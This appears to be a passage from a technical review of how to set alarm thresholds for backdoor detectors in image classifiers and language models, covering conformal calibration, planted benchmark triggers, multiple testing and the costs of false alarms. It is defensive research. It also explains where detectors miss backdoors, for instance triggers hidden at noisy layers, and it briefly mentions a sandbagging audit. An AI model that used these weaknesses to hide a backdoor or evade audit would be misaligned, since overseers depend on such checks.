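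More clean models narrow this range. With *n* clean models, the chance that the true rate is above *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same expression that gave the upper bounds for detectors with no false alarms. An auditor who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore needs 299 clean models to set the threshold, although 99 are enough for an average rate of 1 per cent.

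Some testers leave a margin above the highest clean score. Lelle first set a threshold of 0.10 by hand for the detector that measures how an adapter reacts to candidate phrases. In one version of the test, the highest of four clean adapters scored 0.025, and the threshold of 0.10 would have reduced the detection rate to about 80 per cent. Lelle calls that loss unnecessary, but also warns that the lower threshold describes only those four adapters. Since a threshold set at the highest of four clean scores has an expected false positive rate of 20 per cent, some margin seems sensible, though testers can only guess its size until they have trained more clean adapters.

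### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that extends this counting to any target rate. The auditor compares the suspect's score with those of *n* clean models, known as the calibration set, and computes

p-value = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If clean suspect models come from the same source as the calibration models, an auditor who flags every model with a p-value of 0.05 or lower has an expected false positive rate of at most 5 per cent, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

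With 13 clean models, the number Bullwinkel and colleagues used, the p-value cannot fall below 1/14, or 7.1 per cent. An auditor who wants a false positive rate of 5 per cent could therefore never raise an alarm, however extreme the suspect's score. Raising an alarm requires at least 19 clean models at a rate of 5 per cent, 99 at 1 per cent and 999 at 0.1 per cent.

*IDEA* (2026) uses this rule to judge single steps taken by AI agents that operate apps through a screen. For a target rate α, it ranks the clean scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold to the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that rank is greater than *n*, as it is with 13 scores and a target of 5 per cent, the threshold is infinite.

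UNMASK, the prompt filter of Wang and colleagues, slightly exceeded its 5 per cent target because it set its threshold one rank too low, at the third-highest of 50 clean scores. A new clean score exceeds that threshold with a probability of 3/51, or 5.9 per cent. The conformal rule would have used the second-highest score, for an expected rate of 3.9 per cent.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that if the suspect is clean, every ordering of its score and the calibration scores is equally likely. Clean models with an unfamiliar learning rate or adapter size broke this condition in earlier examples. No formula applied to the old scores can correct for that, but a tester can check for it. *IDEA* splits its clean data into three groups, for fitting the score, setting the threshold and counting false alarms. No app appears in more than one group, so the count measures how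 often the threshold produces false alarms on unfamiliar apps. A tester of model-level detectors could split clean models by base model or training recipe in the same way.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) applies the method in reverse, to pairs of images and captions. Its calibration set consists of pairs that are probably poisoned, and a low p-value means a new pair doesn't resemble them. This limits the share of poisoned pairs that the test wrongly labels clean. A model auditor could limit missed backdoors in the same way, but only by assuming a real attacker's backdoor resembles the ones planted for calibration. That assumption is much less plausible than the corresponding one about clean models, because the attacker chooses the backdoor and has a reason to make it different.

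### Calibrating on stand-in models

Xiang and colleagues built a conformal detector for whole models, which they call a certified backdoor detector. It takes one image from each category, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise, and records the share of copies that the classifier assigns to each category. It averages these shares over the images and uses the largest average as the score. A clean model with ten categories mostly assigns noisy images to their original categories, so its score is close to one tenth. A backdoored model often assigns noisy images from every category to the attacker's target, which raises the score.

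The auditor in their set-up has no clean models, only a small collection of clean images, and uses them to train about 100 shadow models whose scores calibrate the threshold. Because shadow models are trained on so little data, they are poor substitutes for a finished classifier and tend to score higher. This makes the threshold too high, but it doesn't increase false alarms. The guarantee needs only a one-sided version of exchangeability, in which real clean models score no higher than shadow models overall. Xiang and colleagues compared the two sets of scores on four datasets and found that this held.

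To recover some of the lost detections, they tried discarding the highest shadow scores as outliers before setting the threshold. If the auditor discards *m* of *N* scores and uses a significance level α, the guarantee limits the expected false positive rate to

(*m* + *l* + 1) / (*N* + 1), where *l* is α(*N* − *m* + 1) rounded down

The table shows what this gives for *N* = 100 and α = 0.05, alongside the measured rates. The detection rates are averages over three kinds of trigger.

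| Shadow scores discarded | Limit on expected FPR | Measured FPR, traffic signs and house numbers | Measured FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 0% and 0% | 0% | 65% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 0% and 0% | 20% | 77% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 0% and 0% | 25% | 78% |

The limit in the top row is 5.9 per cent instead of 5 because their p-value omits the 1 usually added to the numerator. This matters more with fewer shadow models. With ten, the usual formula could not give a p-value below 9 per cent, but theirs would be zero for any model that outscores all ten, so the detector would flag it. The nominal false positive rate would still be 5 per cent, but the actual rate would only be guaranteed not to exceed 9 per cent.

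Xiang and colleagues say that discarding scores increases false alarms only slightly. They measured no increase on two of the datasets, where detection improved from 84 to 94 per cent. But on CIFAR-10, discarding 20 scores raised detection by 13 percentage points and false alarms by 25, about as much as the limit allows. The measured false alarm rates are also rough, since they are all multiples of 5 per cent and probably come from 20 benign models per dataset.

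The word "certified" refers to a second guarantee, about detection. Suppose that a trigger changes each image by a distance of at most Δ, and that it still works with a probability of at least *r* after the addition of noise of strength σ. The detector is then certain to flag the model if

Δ < σ × [Φ⁻¹(1 − *s*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*)]

Here *s* is the alarm threshold, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 1 and *r* = 0.95, a threshold of 0.3 guarantees detection of triggers up to a distance of 2.2. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces that distance to 1.4. Xiang and colleagues point out that a detection guarantee is useless without a limit on false alarms.

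This work does not provide a comparable guarantee for language models. Noise is harder to define for text than for images, and training 100 shadow language models would take far more compute.

### When the tester plants the triggers

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates an exact false positive rate without testing any clean models. It tests whether a language model has trained on the questions of a public benchmark, which would inflate the model's score. Before releasing the benchmark, its creator adds phrases such as "Trust your intuition-select one!" to a tenth of the questions, then picks one answer option at random for each phrase and marks it as correct wherever the phrase appears. A model that trains on the questions learns to give these answers, so the phrases work as triggers.

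A model that has never seen the benchmark may still favour some option when a phrase appears. But the creator chose the secret option at random, so with *K* options the two match with a probability of 1/*K*, whatever the model's habits. With *B* phrases, the chance of at least τ matches is

Σ C(*B*, *i*) (1/*K*)^*i* (1 − 1/*K*)^(*B* − *i*), summing from *i* = τ to *B*

A test with one phrase and ten options has a false positive rate of 10 per cent. With one phrase, two of five uncontaminated models matched it by chance. With eight phrases, none of the five matched more than one, while the contaminated versions matched seven or eight. The chance that an uncontaminated model matches at least seven of the eight is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about one in 1.4 million.

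The calculation is exact because the randomness comes from the creator's own draw. A conformal test requires the suspect model to resemble the calibration models, whereas this calculation holds for any clean model, however unusual. But the rate is an average over possible draws. If many models choose option A when unsure and the creator draws A for the only phrase, all of them will match. Using several phrases makes this coincidence unlikely.

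This method shows only whether a model has learned triggers that the tester planted. An auditor looking for someone else's backdoor can't use it, because the attacker has kept the trigger and the behaviour secret.

### Many candidates in one model

A threshold also has to allow for the number of strings a detector tests. The vocabulary sweep by Hughes and colleagues tries about 24,000 tokens. If each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false hit, the chance of at least one false hit in a clean model is 1 − 0.9999^24,000, or 91 per cent.

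The usual correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false positive rate for the model by the number of candidates. For a rate of 1 per cent over 24,000 tokens, the test on each token can have a false positive rate of at most 1 in 2.4 million.

To see how much this reduces detection, suppose token scores in a clean model are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a planted trigger's score averages 5 with the same spread. These numbers are invented.

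| Rule for flagging a token | Chance of a false hit per token | Clean models flagged | Planted triggers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 90% |
| Score above 4.93 | 1 in 2.4 million | 1% | 53% |
| Score above 3.72 twice, on separate prompts | 1 in 100 million | 0.02% | 81% |

The correction removes most false alarms but misses almost half the triggers. Retesting the few tokens that pass works much better and takes little extra computation, provided that the scores vary because of the choice of prompts. A token that passed by chance will usually fail on fresh prompts. Neither method removes false alarms from natural triggers, which pass because they really do cause the behaviour.

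The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when candidates tend to score high or low together, as spelling variants of one word may do. An auditor can avoid counting candidates by running the whole search on each clean model, recording its highest score, and comparing the suspect's highest score with those. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* applies this idea to the ten places in the network where it scores each token. It keeps each token's highest score of the ten and does the same for pairs of clean models, so the comparison accounts for picking the highest. With *n* clean models, though, the expected false positive rate is still 1/(*n* + 1), which is high when *n* is small.

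Searching more places can also hide a trigger. In the same study, the highest score from a clean comparison ranged from 0.9 at the quietest place scanned to 14.7 at the noisiest. In one backdoored model, a scan of three layers ranked the trigger first, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it because tokens at noisier places scored higher.

When each score was divided by the highest clean score at the same place, the method identified the triggers of only three of the eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. Triggers have their strongest effect in the same places where clean models score high, so the division weakened the signal along with the noise. Reporting the top token from each of the ten places would have found some triggers that the single best score missed, but the study didn't measure how many false alarms this would add.

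*Neural Cleanse* searched for a backdoor in a classifier that recognised 1,283 people, each a candidate target. It flagged the attacker's target, but also 23 people whom nobody had targeted. The normal curve would predict about 29 false flags. But the clean version of this classifier produced no alarm, so the normal curve is a poor guide to how often the method flags clean models. A tester has to measure that rate by running the full search on clean models.

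### What rarity and cost imply

Suppose an auditor has seen a model's score and now puts the probability of a backdoor at *P*. Flagging the model is a mistake with probability 1 − *P*, and passing it is a mistake with probability *P*. Flagging therefore has the lower expected cost when

*P* × cost of a miss > (1 − *P*) × cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by (1 − *P*) × cost of a miss turns this into a condition on the odds, *P* / (1 − *P*). By Bayes' rule, those odds are the odds before the scan, π / (1 − π), times the likelihood ratio of the score. The auditor should therefore flag the model when

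likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × ((1 − π) / π)

The table gives the cut-off for several base rates and costs.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | 1 in 100 backdoored | 1 in 1,000 backdoored | 1 in 10,000 backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

If one model in a thousand is backdoored and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the auditor needs a likelihood ratio of about 100 to flag a model. If a miss is 500 times as bad, a ratio of 2 is enough. The rarity of backdoors therefore doesn't by itself justify a strict threshold. A cut-off below 1, as in the bottom left cell, means the auditor should flag even some models whose score is weak evidence that they are clean.

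The extraction scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues has a likelihood ratio of 88 if its false positive rate is 1 per cent. At a base rate of one backdoored model in a thousand, acting on its alarms is then worthwhile if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. If the false positive rate is instead at its upper bound of 21 per cent, a miss has to be more than about 230 times as bad.

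The same rule gives a threshold for the invented detector from the opening section, which caught 70, 90 and 97 per cent of backdoored models at false positive rates of 1, 5 and 20 per cent. The table shows the total loss from mistakes over 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, counting each false alarm as one unit of loss.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 500 |
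|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.8 | 999 | 30 | 1,299 | 15,999 |
| 0.5 | 4,995 | 10 | 5,095 | 9,995 |
| 0.3 | 19,980 | 3 | 20,010 | 21,480 |

If a miss is weighted at 10, the auditor does best to leave the detector off. If a miss is weighted at 500, the best of these thresholds is 0.5, even though fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong.

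The rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which is only roughly true. Investigators may come to ignore frequent alarms, as Axelsson feared, and a team has time to investigate only a limited number. A team with time for 50 investigations a year could investigate the 50 highest-scoring models, in which case its capacity sets the threshold.

### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the auditor does next. The auditor may try to remove the suspected backdoor, which may damage a model that never had one. *LoRA as Oracle* measured this damage, but only for image classifiers. Its detector wrongly flagged 12 clean models, and an automatic repair then trained each one to ignore a trigger that did not exist. The repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and 4.7 at worst. The worst case looks mild partly because the repair rejects any version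 of the model that loses more than five points.

The average loss in accuracy across all 48 clean models was about 0.7 points. Repairing every model without running detection first could lower accuracy far more. Two other repair methods, NAD and I-BAU, removed real backdoors more thoroughly in the study's tests but lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 models by 20 to 31 points on average. One clean model ended up below 10 per cent accuracy. An auditor needs much stronger evidence of a backdoor before applying a destructive repair.

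These figures give little idea of what a needless repair would do to a language model. An image classifier has one task, and its accuracy measures most of what the owner cares about. A chatbot has many abilities, so its average test score could stay almost the same even if it lost one of them.

For a language model, the main burden of an alarm may be the time it takes to investigate. The auditors in the UK sandbagging exercise had 48 person-hours for each model. At that pace, investigating 10,000 false alarms from a large model hub would take 480,000 person-hours.

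When Cheng and colleagues flag a model, they imply that its developer trained on the test questions, and a false claim could damage the developer's reputation. A miss only leaves an inflated benchmark score undetected, so their very low false positive rates make sense. The priorities are nearly reversed for an agency vetting a model for a sensitive system, where a miss could do more harm than a false alarm.

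### A cheap scan and then a closer inspection

An auditor can limit the harm from false alarms by running a quick scan on every model and a slower inspection only on those the scan flags. A false alarm from the scan then leads only to an unnecessary inspection, so the scan can have a low threshold. A false alarm from the inspection may lead the auditor to reject a good model or accuse its supplier, so the inspection needs a higher threshold.

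Suppose the scan and the inspection each catch 90 per cent of backdoored models, with false positive rates of 5 and 1 per cent respectively. If their errors are independent, the combined detection rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, and the combined false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 per cent. The table applies these rates to 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored.

| Procedure | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Precision |
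|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Inspection of every model | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Scan, then inspection, with independent errors | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Scan, then inspection, with the same natural triggers fooling both | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |

If the two steps make independent errors, together they raise precision to 62 per cent, and the auditor inspects 5,085 models instead of 100,000. But they also miss nine more backdoors than either step would alone.

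The last row assumes that every clean model the inspection would wrongly flag has a natural trigger that also sets off the scan. The inspection then flags 999 of the 4,995 clean models that reach it, or 20 per cent, although its false positive rate across all clean models is 1 per cent. Precision is 7.5 per cent, slightly lower than inspecting every model would give. The scan still saves work, but it no longer makes an alarm more trustworthy.

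*Neural Cleanse* includes a two-step search that mainly saves time. A full search over 1,283 categories took 5.2 hours. The two-step version stops the search early, keeps the 100 most suspicious categories and completes the search only for those. It still found the attacker's target, and it wrongly flagged nine categories instead of 23. But both steps search for a small patch, so a category with a strong natural trigger would get through both and be wrongly flagged.

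Steps that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. An auditor could scan the weights for suspicious tokens, as in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, and then run the model to see whether those tokens change its behaviour. The second step would clear harmless phrases that the model had only learned to recognise, but it would also clear a backdoor that no longer works. In one of the study's models, the trigger still ranked first in the weights after further training had destroyed the backdoor. Passing that model is reasonable if the auditor cares only about how it will behave, but it is a mistake if the auditor wants to know whether someone tampered with it.

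Even independent tests will often agree by chance when they have few answers to choose from, so agreement between two tests can also be weaker evidence than it looks. *LoRA as Oracle* uses two probes, one based on real images and one on images generated from the model. Each probe lists categories that an attacker may have targeted, and the detector raises an alarm when the probes agree. On clean models this happened in 10 of 24 cases with ten categories, and in 2 of 24 with 43 or 100 categories. The paper attributes the false alarms to overlap between independent lists. If each list held two categories picked at random, the lists would overlap 38 per cent of the time with ten categories, 9 per cent with 43 and 4 per cent with 100, which is close to the measured rates.

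To be useful, a scan must also clear most clean models. If an auditor took a closer look at every model that the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* labeled "suspicious", they would inspect every clean model.

To find out whether a scan and an inspection make the same mistakes, a tester has to run the inspection on clean models that the scan has flagged. The tester needs at least 299 of these models to show that the inspection wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of them. If the scan flags one clean model in 20, the tester would have to start with about 6,000 clean models.
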